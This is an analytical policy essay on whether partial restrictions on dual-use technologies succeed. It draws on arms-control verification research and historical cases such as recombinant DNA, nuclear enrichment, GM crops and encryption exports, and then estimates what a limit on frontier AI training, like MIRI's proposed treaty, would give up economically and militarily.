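The talks of the 1920s and 1930s fit this well. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could track them, and the naval treaties provided for no inspections. Negotiators also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

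Inspections also nearly prevented the INF Treaty. The United States first demanded access to any missile site at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The final treaty gave each side continuous access to one production site. At the Soviet site, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of the legal ones.

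Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off led to war in Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the sites inspectors most wanted to see included his palaces and his bodyguards' offices. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

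### Twenty-four weapon technologies

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this trade-off worse. They cover 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from firearms to cyber weapons. They split some into periods because the technology changed so much, which gives 29 episodes, and rate each episode on two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions come from the same development process, how people deploy them, and how fast a civilian version can become a weapon. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look like commercial ones.

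Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and how cheap each additional use is. Vaynman and Volpe adapted the concept from economic research on general-purpose technologies. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn mostly about nuclear technology, while inspectors at a drone factory might learn about many weapons and products.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | With some agreement |
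|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | 2 |
| High | High | 16 | 16 |
| Low | Low | 6 | 3 |
| Low | High | 5 | 1 |

The two easiest cases are long-range rockets since 1970 and early space technology. Most conventional weapons are easy to recognise but widely used. For these, states typically relied on their own intelligence or restricted where inspectors could go. Chemical and nuclear technology are hard to recognise but have narrower military uses, so states could accept intrusive inspections.

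Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone", where states need inspections to spot cheating but can't accept what inspectors would see. The five episodes in it are cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970, and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology has an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too.

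Space technology began in the group that is easiest to limit and moved to the dead zone. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and American officials were confident they could recognise such a weapon. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also destroy it. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the United States refused. Armed forces and businesses also increasingly depended on satellites, which made inspections more dangerous. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed, even though the same two governments were signing missile treaties.

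### Is it observability or value?

In this data, states agreed on some limit in all 18 episodes where military use was easy to recognise, but in only 4 of the 11 where it was hard. The contrast is still large without the three episodes in which victors imposed the limits on a defeated country. States agreed to limit battleships and long-range missiles even though these were among the most important weapons of their time, so high military value doesn't rule out an agreement.

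But "some agreement" can mean a very small restriction. Lasers count as a success because states banned blinding weapons, although armies kept nearly all their lasers. Firearms and machine guns also count as successes. Vaynman and Volpe wanted to explain whether states could design an agreement, not how much they gave up or how long it lasted. For airships, the table lists only the limits that the victors imposed on a defeated country, so it omits the 1899 ban, which lapsed as aircraft improved.

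The landmine withdrawals are evidence that a weapon's value matters separately from how easily rivals can observe it. Mines were about as easy to hide in 2025 as in 1997, and the withdrawing countries never said they had trouble checking on other members. They left because they wanted the weapon more and their likely enemy had never joined. Japan's exit from the naval treaties was similar, since battleships were still easy to count in 1934. Observability seems to matter most for whether rivals can make a deal, while what a state would gain by breaking the limits often decides how long the deal lasts.

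Value may also explain part of the dead zone. Technologies with high integration have many uses, so states have more to lose by restricting them, regardless of what inspectors could see. For example, Coe and Vaynman suggest in a footnote that the interwar powers could have solved their monitoring problem by banning all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, because inspectors would not have had to tell tractor factories from tank factories. They add that the civilian economy might have lost too much, and that their model doesn't capture this loss. In the terms used earlier, the model includes R but leaves out V − S.

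The study also depends on judgement. The two researchers who developed the theory also rated the technologies and decided where one episode ended and the next began. Only seven episodes fall in the best and worst groups combined, so a few different ratings could change the pattern. Even the successes have more than one possible explanation. Coe and Vaynman attribute the 1972 missile agreement to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it mainly to the move of military missiles into underground silos, which made them easy to tell from space rockets. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval inside a country, which has little to do with technology, can also lead its rivals to seek agreements.

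Vaynman and Volpe's data covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They excluded electricity, microprocessors, communications and manufacturing techniques. They say most of these would have fallen in the dead zone, and that no international agreement limits them. Including these technologies would have made the theory look stronger, but Vaynman and Volpe thought it would be misleading, because states would gain little from restraining them and so have hardly tried.

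## Can part of a general-purpose technology be restricted?

Governments have hardly ever tried to give up a whole general-purpose technology. They have more often used partial restraint, banning one dangerous use, component or capability and allowing the rest, as they did with military lasers. Proposals for AI often take the same form. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests a training compute threshold that would stop larger training runs but leave current systems in use.

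Suppose a technology is worth 100 a year to a country, and its one dangerous use accounts for 2 of that. If a rule removes only the dangerous use, the country loses 2, however central the technology is. But if the rule also makes the other uses a tenth less valuable, the country loses almost 12. The loss from a partial restriction therefore depends heavily on how well a rule can separate the dangerous use from the others.

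An objector can accept all of this and still argue that the part people gave up may have been economically marginal, even though the technology as a whole was central.

### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and infect people. Berg postponed the experiment.

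In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody had the power to enforce this moratorium, but no scientist is known to have broken it.

The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that depended on the risk. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The scientists continued to rule out a few experiments, such as those using DNA from very dangerous microbes.

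The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the plan into detailed rules in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment and a short list of forbidden experiments. The rules applied only to federally funded researchers, though companies generally followed them too.

The rules on recombinant DNA did hinder some researchers. In 1978 a Harvard group trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to fly to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military site, where contamination ruined the experiment. Scientists working with Genentech, then a tiny company, avoided most of the restrictions on human DNA by assembling the gene from chemicals, and they succeeded first. American regulators approved the resulting insulin in 1982, so the rules may have affected who made it first more than when patients got it.

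The NIH began loosening the rules in 1978, as evidence grew that the danger was smaller than feared. In one test, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that it was far less infectious to mice than the virus. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt, but American researchers still need special approval to clone the genes for the deadliest toxins, or to make a dangerous microbe resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. So part of the 1974 list has stayed restricted for half a century while biotechnology became a huge industry.

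The scientists who accepted these limits had good reasons of their own. They would have been the first people infected in an accident, and they feared that Congress would pass stricter rules if they did nothing. They also gave up little, since most only had to wait or use a safer laboratory.

The organisers of Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the conference, but the Soviet government was then setting up Biopreparat, partly to use the new genetics in weapons. The rules worked among scientists who wanted to publish their results but did not constrain a secret military programme.

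### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. She was the only live birth from 277 reconstructed eggs. Dozens of countries have since banned reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby with the same genes as an existing person.

Attempts to ban cloning embryos for research along with reproductive cloning failed in the United States and at the United Nations. The US House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to outlaw all human cloning, but the Senate never agreed. The United States therefore still has no national law against reproductive cloning, although the Food and Drug Administration says that nobody may attempt it without its permission. Almost every government opposed cloning babies, but disagreement about research prevented a worldwide treaty, and in 2005 the United Nations settled for a nonbinding declaration.

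Other kinds of cloning continued. Companies clone cattle, horses and pets. In 2013 scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, and in 2018 a Chinese laboratory announced two cloned monkeys. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned person exists. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 that a cloned baby had been born but offered no proof.

Barnett and colleagues discount the ban on human cloning, and they are right that people gave up little. Infertile couples have other ways to have children, and cloned animals often die before birth or soon after. Few parents would want to take that risk even if cloning were legal, so the ban has barely been tested.

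A restriction related to the one on human cloning has been broken. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of embryos and that twin girls had been born. Chinese regulations forbade this, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. He had worked largely in secret until a journalist found his clinical trial records and he published videos about the births. Someone who wanted to clone a child without publicity might be much harder to catch.

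### Reactors without enrichment

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons share two technologies, enrichment and reprocessing. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the type that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for most reactors and to about 90% for a bomb. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or into weapons.

The machines that enrich uranium for fuel can also enrich it for bombs, and most of the work of reaching bomb grade is done by the time the uranium is ready for a reactor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel under inspection. Under a stricter rule of their own, countries that sell nuclear equipment avoid selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, though they sell reactors fairly freely.

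They adopted this policy after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published joint guidelines in 1978. France also dropped sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan under American pressure.

About 30 countries run power reactors today, and roughly half as many can enrich uranium. Those that cannot lose little because they can buy fuel, and enrichment accounts for only a few per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity. The United Arab Emirates promised the United States in 2009 that it would neither enrich nor reprocess. It then built four reactors, which now supply about a quarter of its electricity.

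Reprocessing looked more valuable in the 1970s, when many governments expected uranium to run short and planned to fuel a new generation of reactors with plutonium. The United States stopped commercial reprocessing in 1977 anyway. Uranium turned out to be plentiful, so the United States gave up less than people had expected.

For a government that wants a bomb, enrichment and reprocessing are the most valuable parts of nuclear technology, and such governments have got around the controls:

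- Pakistan obtained centrifuge designs in the 1970s through A.Q. Khan, an engineer who had worked for a contractor to a European enrichment company in the Netherlands. It tested weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.
- North Korea reprocessed fuel from a reactor it had built itself, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.
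- Iran secretly built an enrichment plant at Natanz, which an exile group exposed in 2002. A 2015 agreement limited Iran to uranium enriched to 3.67%. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching to 60%. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025.

Iran said it needed to enrich uranium for electricity, but Russia was already supplying the fuel for Iran's only nuclear power station. The Iranian government evidently valued enrichment for another reason, whether a weapon, the option to build one or national prestige.

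The controls therefore put little burden on most countries and delayed the few that wanted weapons, but did not reliably stop them. The length of the delays is hard to estimate because those countries also lacked money and expertise. Some customers that follow the rules also resent the arrangement. South Korea, which runs more than 25 reactors on imported fuel, lobbied for years to be allowed to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. In November 2025, the United States said it would support a process toward allowing both for civilian use.

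### Genetically modified crops

European governments restricted genetically modified (GM) crops much more severely than laboratory work in genetic engineering. In June 1999 five members of the European Union said they would block approvals of new GM crops until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were in place. Approvals stopped until 2004. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, and almost all of it is in Spain and Portugal. Since 2015 each country has been able to ban cultivation on its own territory, and most have.

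Europeans kept much of the benefit of GM crops by importing them. The European Union imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soya beans and soya meal a year, mostly for animal feed, and most of it comes from GM plants grown in the Americas.

Park and colleagues estimated in 2011 that European farmers could earn €443–929 million more a year by growing GM varieties of five crops where they suited local conditions. That is about 0.1–0.3% of the value of European farm output, and a negligible share of the whole economy. The cost of restricting GM crops may be higher if it includes environmental effects. Kovak and colleagues calculated in 2022 that wider use of GM crops in Europe could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, worth about €1.7 billion at €50 a tonne. Most of that reduction depends on the assumption that higher European yields would save forests elsewhere, which is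 hard to check.

Some of the loss fell on people outside Europe rather than on European voters. African governments that hoped to export food to Europe had a reason to avoid GM crops, and in 2002 Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a famine, partly for fear of losing exports to Europe.

Europe's restriction of GM crops may not have removed a real danger. Scientific reviews have generally found that approved GM crops are as safe to eat as conventional ones. The restriction lasted because many consumers disliked GM food, supermarkets could sell alternatives, and farmers lost too little to force a change.

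Inspectors could also enforce the European Union's rules on genetically modified (GM) crops because conventional GM plants contain inserted DNA that a laboratory can find in a grain sample. Newer gene-editing techniques can instead make a small change that might have arisen naturally, so a test may detect the change without revealing how it got there. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM rules covered gene-edited plants too, but inspectors could not reliably enforce this on imports.

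In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt plants with a limited number of edits that conventional breeding could also have produced. Seed packets would carry a label, but food would not. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers and plants with genes from unrelated species would stay under the stricter rules. England had already passed a similar law in 2023.

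### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

From the 1690s Parliament tried to stop other countries from getting British machines, beginning with frames for knitting silk stockings. Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977) lists later acts that covered cotton machinery, metalworking tools, and equipment for making paper, glass and pottery. Skilled workers could not legally emigrate until 1824.

By 1841 only part of Britain's ban on machinery exports was left. Manufacturers could freely export steam engines and most machine tools. The government licensed exports of machines that prepared fibres for spinning, but still banned exports of most spinning machines. In effect, Britain exported the general-purpose technology and tried to keep back the specialised equipment that gave its textile makers an advantage.

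Customs officers testified that it was very difficult to tell banned machinery from legal machinery, according to Joseph Hume, a member of Parliament, whose 1825 remarks are in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Exporters took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. If officers seized some of the pieces, nobody else wanted them, so the owner could buy them back for almost nothing and ship them again.

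In a February 1841 debate, also in Hansard, the Manchester MP Mark Philips said an exporter had shipped 500 blades for trimming woollen cloth under the name "chaff cutters", a farm tool. Another exporter told the licensing office that his machine would leave the country within 24 hours whether or not he got a licence. Philips also quoted a pamphlet by machine-makers, which said that smuggling out a complete cotton mill cost 25% of its value on average. The machine-makers wanted the law repealed, so they had a reason to make it look unenforceable, but the customs officers largely agreed with them.

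Emigrants also took restricted technology out of Britain. William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter, was building spinning machines in Belgium by 1799, and in 1817 his son John founded a large engineering works there, according to Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*. Britain also sold foreigners the machine tools they needed to make their own textile machinery.

The future prime minister William Gladstone, then in charge of the Board of Trade, moved to repeal the ban in August 1843. In his speech, recorded in Hansard, he worked out how little the ban still achieved:

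1. Foreign machines cost 20–30% more than British ones.
2. A foreign buyer of a British machine would pay about 10% for transport and 10–15% in import duty.
3. Repeal would therefore save that buyer only 5–10% of the machine's price.
4. Machinery made up at most 5% of the value of the finished goods, so foreign cloth would become 0.25–0.5% cheaper.

The ban hurt British machine-makers. They told Gladstone that repeal would bring at least £300,000 of orders to Lancashire, and that they would otherwise get a tenth as much. Belgium's machinery exports had grown from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838. An Italian buyer had recently ordered from Belgium because he could not legally buy in England. The ban also hurt British inventors, who had to open a foreign factory or sell the rights cheaply if they patented a banned machine abroad.

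The ban was meant to benefit textile manufacturers, and some still wanted it. An 1825 petition from Nottingham, also in Hansard, credited the ban with immense advantages over foreign competitors. Charles Hindley, who opposed repeal in 1843, thought the government could stop the smuggling by requiring machine makers to list every machine they built, since their workers and neighbours knew which ones were for export. Nobody tried this, so the ban failed partly because Parliament never funded serious enforcement.

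The ban may have worked better earlier. The American Economic Association (2017), reporting on research by the economist Réka Juhász, says that Britain kept most of its engineers and skilled workers at home in the early nineteenth century, and that France struggled to catch up despite sending spies to steal blueprints. Gladstone said that foreign manufacturers who relied on smugglers had once paid 50% more for machinery than British manufacturers did. The ban worked like a heavy tax on foreign competitors until they learned to make the machines themselves.

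### American controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, the United States classified encryption equipment as a munition, and exporters needed a separate licence for each sale. The aim was to let American intelligence agencies keep reading foreign messages.

Barnett and colleagues say that American efforts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. The full record is less favourable to their argument, because Diffie and Landau (2000) conclude in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that export controls on encryption succeeded for about 40 of their 50 years. Both opposed the controls and worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from repeal, so they had no reason to exaggerate how well the controls worked.

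The controls on encryption were easy to accept while governments and armies were almost the only customers. As companies began linking their computers, they needed encryption too. Officials could not draw a workable line between civilian and military versions, because a system strong enough to protect a large bank transfer can also protect a military secret. The government could exempt banks while they were the main commercial users, but once people shopped online, almost any business might need the same protection.

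Officials then tried to restrict encryption according to its strength. In a 1992 deal, they agreed to approve certain products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits, which gives about a trillion possible keys. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found such a key in eight days on one $83,000 computer, which could have tried every key in 15 days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same machine would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key. Customers who knew how much weaker 40-bit keys were didn't want the export version.

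The government also proposed a standard called Clipper in 1993. It used stronger encryption, but federal agencies would hold copies of the keys. Few people bought products that used it.

Exporters and programmers found several ways around the controls. Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, a strong email encryption program, and a grand jury investigated him for over a year without bringing charges. MIT Press published the program as a book, in type that a computer could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop it. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) describes some legal methods. For example, an American company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would then add the encryption.

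The National Research Council still thought the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption abroad. Foreign companies sold many stand-alone encryption products, but few offered popular software with encryption built in, and most people use whatever comes with the program they already have. The major powers were among the most important intelligence targets, but the controls did little against them because those countries designed their own codes.

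American companies and their customers bore much of the burden of the export rules. The software industry made about half its sales abroad, and selling two versions of a product was expensive, so companies often gave Americans the weaker one. Netscape, for instance, offered strong encryption in the boxed version of its web browser, but far more Americans downloaded the weaker export version. Some of the weakness outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that about 8% of the million most popular websites were still vulnerable to an attack that forced secure connections to use the old export-grade encryption.

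The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* traces the stages of the government's retreat from 1996 onward. In 1998 the government eased controls on 56-bit products, and in January 2000 it allowed exports with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. By then Congress was close to passing a similar law, European governments were loosening their own controls, and Vice President Al Gore wanted Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. The military also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security, but companies had little reason to make it if they couldn't export it. A much narrower restriction survived, with stricter rules for some sales to foreign governments and for products that protect whole communication networks.

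A similar problem arose in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

### When partial restraint works

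| Restriction | Could the dangerous part be separated? | Were breaches visible? | Value of the restricted part | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky recombinant DNA experiments | Yes, by type of experiment | Usually in open science, not in secret programmes | Low | Moratorium for 7 months, strict rules for a few years, a short list ever since |
| Human reproductive cloning | Yes, because research can stop before pregnancy | Often not, unless someone talks | Low | Since the late 1990s, with no confirmed breach |
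| Spread of enrichment and reprocessing | Partly, because the same plants can make fuel or bomb material | Often only after years | Low for electricity, very high for weapons | Since the 1970s, with several serious breaches |
| Growing GM crops in Europe | Yes for older GM crops, poorly for gene-edited ones | Yes for older GM crops | Low | Since the late 1990s, now loosening for gene-edited plants |
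| British machinery exports | Poorly | Rarely | High at first, low by 1843 | Almost 150 years in law, much less in practice |
| American encryption exports | Poorly once encryption became ordinary software | Rarely | Low at first, high by the 1990s | About 40 years, then mostly gone within ten |

Partial restrictions seem to last longest when officials can say clearly what is forbidden and the permitted part of the technology gives most people nearly everything they want. For example, reactor owners could buy fuel, biologists could clone embryos for research, and European farmers could import feed. These conditions can disappear as technology changes. Gene editing blurred the line between modified and ordinary plants, and the Internet turned encryption from military equipment into something many businesses needed.

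Visibility matters much more when the forbidden part of a technology is valuable to somebody. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a bigger gain from cheating requires better monitoring. The cloning ban may have held, even though a breach would be hard to see, because hardly anyone wants to break it.

Six cases chosen by hand cannot firmly establish any of this. Anyone filling in the table already knows how each restriction turned out, and may therefore judge the lines to be clear in the successes and blurred in the failures. The two clearest failures were also attempts to keep something from foreigners, while most of the successes limited what people did at home. That difference might explain the results just as well as separability does, although the nuclear suppliers also restricted foreigners and partly succeeded.

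In most of these cases, ordinary users had little interest in the part that worried the authorities. Encryption was the main exception. Intelligence agencies feared codes they could not break, and by the 1990s customers wanted to buy such codes.

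## How much would a limit on frontier AI give up?

The objection's third premise is that frontier AI is not a marginal good. AI already accounts for much of American investment, but a limit on training new models would leave existing ones in use. The lasting loss would be what the new models would have added to the economy, which forecasts imply could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half of national output.

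### What AI contributes now

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, by the first official estimate (BEA, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Investment in information processing equipment, which includes the computers in data centres, grew at a rate of 37.4% (Boston 25 News, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). On 25 November the Commerce Department raised its estimate of economic growth to 4.3%, mainly because of stronger AI-related consumption and investment (HeadTopics, *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正*, 2026).

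The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists have to estimate its contribution from other categories. Three Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points to first-quarter growth of 2.1%, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Imports reduce the contribution because GDP counts only domestic production and many of the chips come from abroad. Advisor Perspectives (2026), a website for investors, estimates a full point for 2026. It counts the whole $300 billion increase it expects in the largest cloud companies' investment, which would bring that investment to almost $700 billion. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) puts the contribution for 2025 at 0.4 points.

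These figures all measure spending on AI, which is a cost. If a limit reduced that spending, some of the workers and materials it pays for would go to other uses. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that AI spending is already drawing them away from other uses. Investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and computer prices, which had been falling, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter.

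A sudden limit could still cause a recession, because hopes for AI have supported share prices, and households spend less when those prices fall. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that flat household wealth in 2026 would take about two-thirds of a percentage point off growth. A 7% fall in American share prices in the second half of the year would be enough to cause that. The damage would probably be temporary, and investors could cause it without any limit by selling AI shares, as they had begun to do by late November.

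The usefulness of existing AI matters more, and it is harder to measure. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans and 37% of workers used generative AI in August 2025. At the end of 2025, only around 18% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the company's annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by then, and AI companies' sales have grown quickly since. Revenue probably understates the value, since many people use free versions and paying customers may gain more than they pay.

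Bick, Blandin and Deming found in a 2024 survey that Americans who used generative AI at work saved 5.4% of their hours. They estimated that this raised the productivity of the whole workforce by about 1.1%. Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked surveys of Danish workers to official records, found that users saved about 3% of their time but that their pay and hours did not change. If the American estimate is right, the models of 2024 were worth roughly 1% of output, or $300 billion a year, and newer models are probably worth more. A limit that let people keep using existing models would preserve this benefit.

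### Low and high growth forecasts

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would take over or assist by the average saving on each:

4.6% of tasks × 14.4% lower cost = 0.66%

The 4.6% comes from research suggesting that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks and would be profitable for companies to use in just under a quarter of those within ten years. In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, made a slightly more optimistic projection that AI would make American output 1.5% larger by 2035 and nearly 3% larger by 2055.

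Erdil and Besiroglu, who later co-founded Mechanize, argued in 2023 that AI able to do almost any job could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or roughly 30% a year. They thought this had about an even chance of happening by 2100.

The forecasts differ mainly because they assume AI will be able to do very different shares of all work. Suppose that producing anything takes a fixed mix of tasks, and that AI does a share *s* of them for free. The people who used to do those tasks move to the others, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). With Acemoglu's share of 4.6%, output could not rise by more than 5%, however good AI became at those tasks. Output would double if AI did half of all tasks, and grow a hundredfold if it did 99%. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which are presumably the hardest.

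Stanford economist Jones (2025) sees signs of such bottlenecks in the history of computing. Information technology's share of American GDP has stayed between about 2% and 3.2% since 1985, although computers have become vastly more powerful. People who expect explosive growth can answer that computers still needed humans to do everything else, while a machine able to do any job would not.

The two kinds of forecast also assume different AI systems. Acemoglu's is mostly about wider use of AI like that of 2024, so a limit would leave much of the gain he predicts. Forecasts of explosive growth depend on systems that nobody has built yet, which a limit would prevent.

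The output lost to a ten-year limit depends heavily on how much new systems would have added to growth. If they would have added 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, output would end up about 1% lower than without the limit. If they would have raised annual growth from 2% to 10%, output would end up about 55% lower.

### Military value

The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI with electricity in *Engines of Power*. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces gradually and through many uses at once, from communications to the factories that make weapons. In their view, countries gain more from adopting the technology widely across their industries than from being first to a particular weapon. If AI follows this pattern, armies could spend years finding uses for existing models and would lose little from a short limit.

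Military planners seem to be in more of a hurry. In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He evidently expects each new model to be noticeably better than the last. China's government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon.

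The planned spending is more modest. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, a little over 1% of the roughly $1 trillion it wanted for defence. Officials also have reasons to exaggerate what a new technology will do, as the forecasts for Boeing's supersonic airliner showed.

An army would lose less from a joint limit than its own plans suggest, because its enemies would go without the newer models too. But the country in the lead loses more than the one behind. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, makes a similar point about monitoring in *Proving the Negative* (2026). A country that expects to fall behind may welcome an agreement that gives warning of its rival's progress, while a leader that expects its advantage to become permanent has little reason to join.

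### What the MIRI agreement would stop

The most detailed proposal for a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods. In a draft treaty of November 2025, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these rules:

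- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Developers may train existing models further, but with no more than 10^23 operations.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips in a monitored facility.
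- Governments ban research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the rules.

Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so cheating on a permitted cluster would be slow. Many existing models also took more computation to train than the ceiling allows. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25.

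People could keep using all of these models. Companies could also write better software around them, because the research ban doesn't cover methods that leave a model's internal numbers unchanged. The draft allows for specialised AI such as self-driving cars. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took so little computation to train, by Epoch AI's estimate, that it would not even have needed monitoring.

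The research ban adds to what would be given up, but the limit would not stay effective for long without it. Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year, according to one estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a level of ability that takes ten times the permitted computation today would be possible within the limit in about two years. Other estimates of the pace are much higher.

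Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, and creating some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They also think it might have to last for decades. As with a freeze on railway building, the loss would grow as the missed progress accumulated.

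### Is most of the value still to come?

Critics of a limit think existing models offer only a small part of what AI will be worth. In Mechanize's view, the largest gain would come from a machine that can do any job, and nothing available today is a close enough substitute. Aguirre (2025) supports a limit but agrees about the size of the potential gain. In *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that companies hope to capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing human labour.

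The physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. He wants to forbid systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once, and he argues that people can get most of AI's benefits without them. He thinks tools that lack at least one of those properties could still speed up medicine, science and education while leaving people in control.

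AlphaFold supports Aguirre's view, because it was a major scientific advance and can do almost nothing outside biology. But scientists still have to decide which proteins to study, test drugs in patients and interpret the results. By the bottleneck arithmetic, excellent tools could double or triple output, which is far less than the hundredfold gain from automating everything. If Aguirre is right that people mostly want better medicine and more useful software, they may not miss the rest of that gain for some time.

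Investment in AI doesn't show how much a limit on frontier models would give up. Cloud companies are spending far more than existing models could justify at current sales, so they must expect much more revenue later. Some of that revenue could come from wider use of models like today's. A data centre can be used to train new models or run old ones, so building one doesn't show which the company expects to be profitable.

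### How waiting changes the cost

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to limit AI if they wait too long. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize.) Part of his argument is that limits will become harder politically as companies, armies and individuals come to rely on AI, because the most obvious losses from a limit will grow, even if the danger of carrying on is greater. The American encryption controls ran into the same problem. Investors are building data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, and AI companies will have more money for lobbying. Many people may also become attached to AI companions, or hope for cures that companies have promised. He notes that job losses and misuse could instead lead the public to favour a limit.

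Dependence on existing models doesn't by itself increase what a limit on training would give up, because people could keep using those models. One advantage of waiting is that the models they keep would be better. A limit imposed in 2026 would leave a more capable substitute for the next generation of AI than one imposed in 2023 would have.

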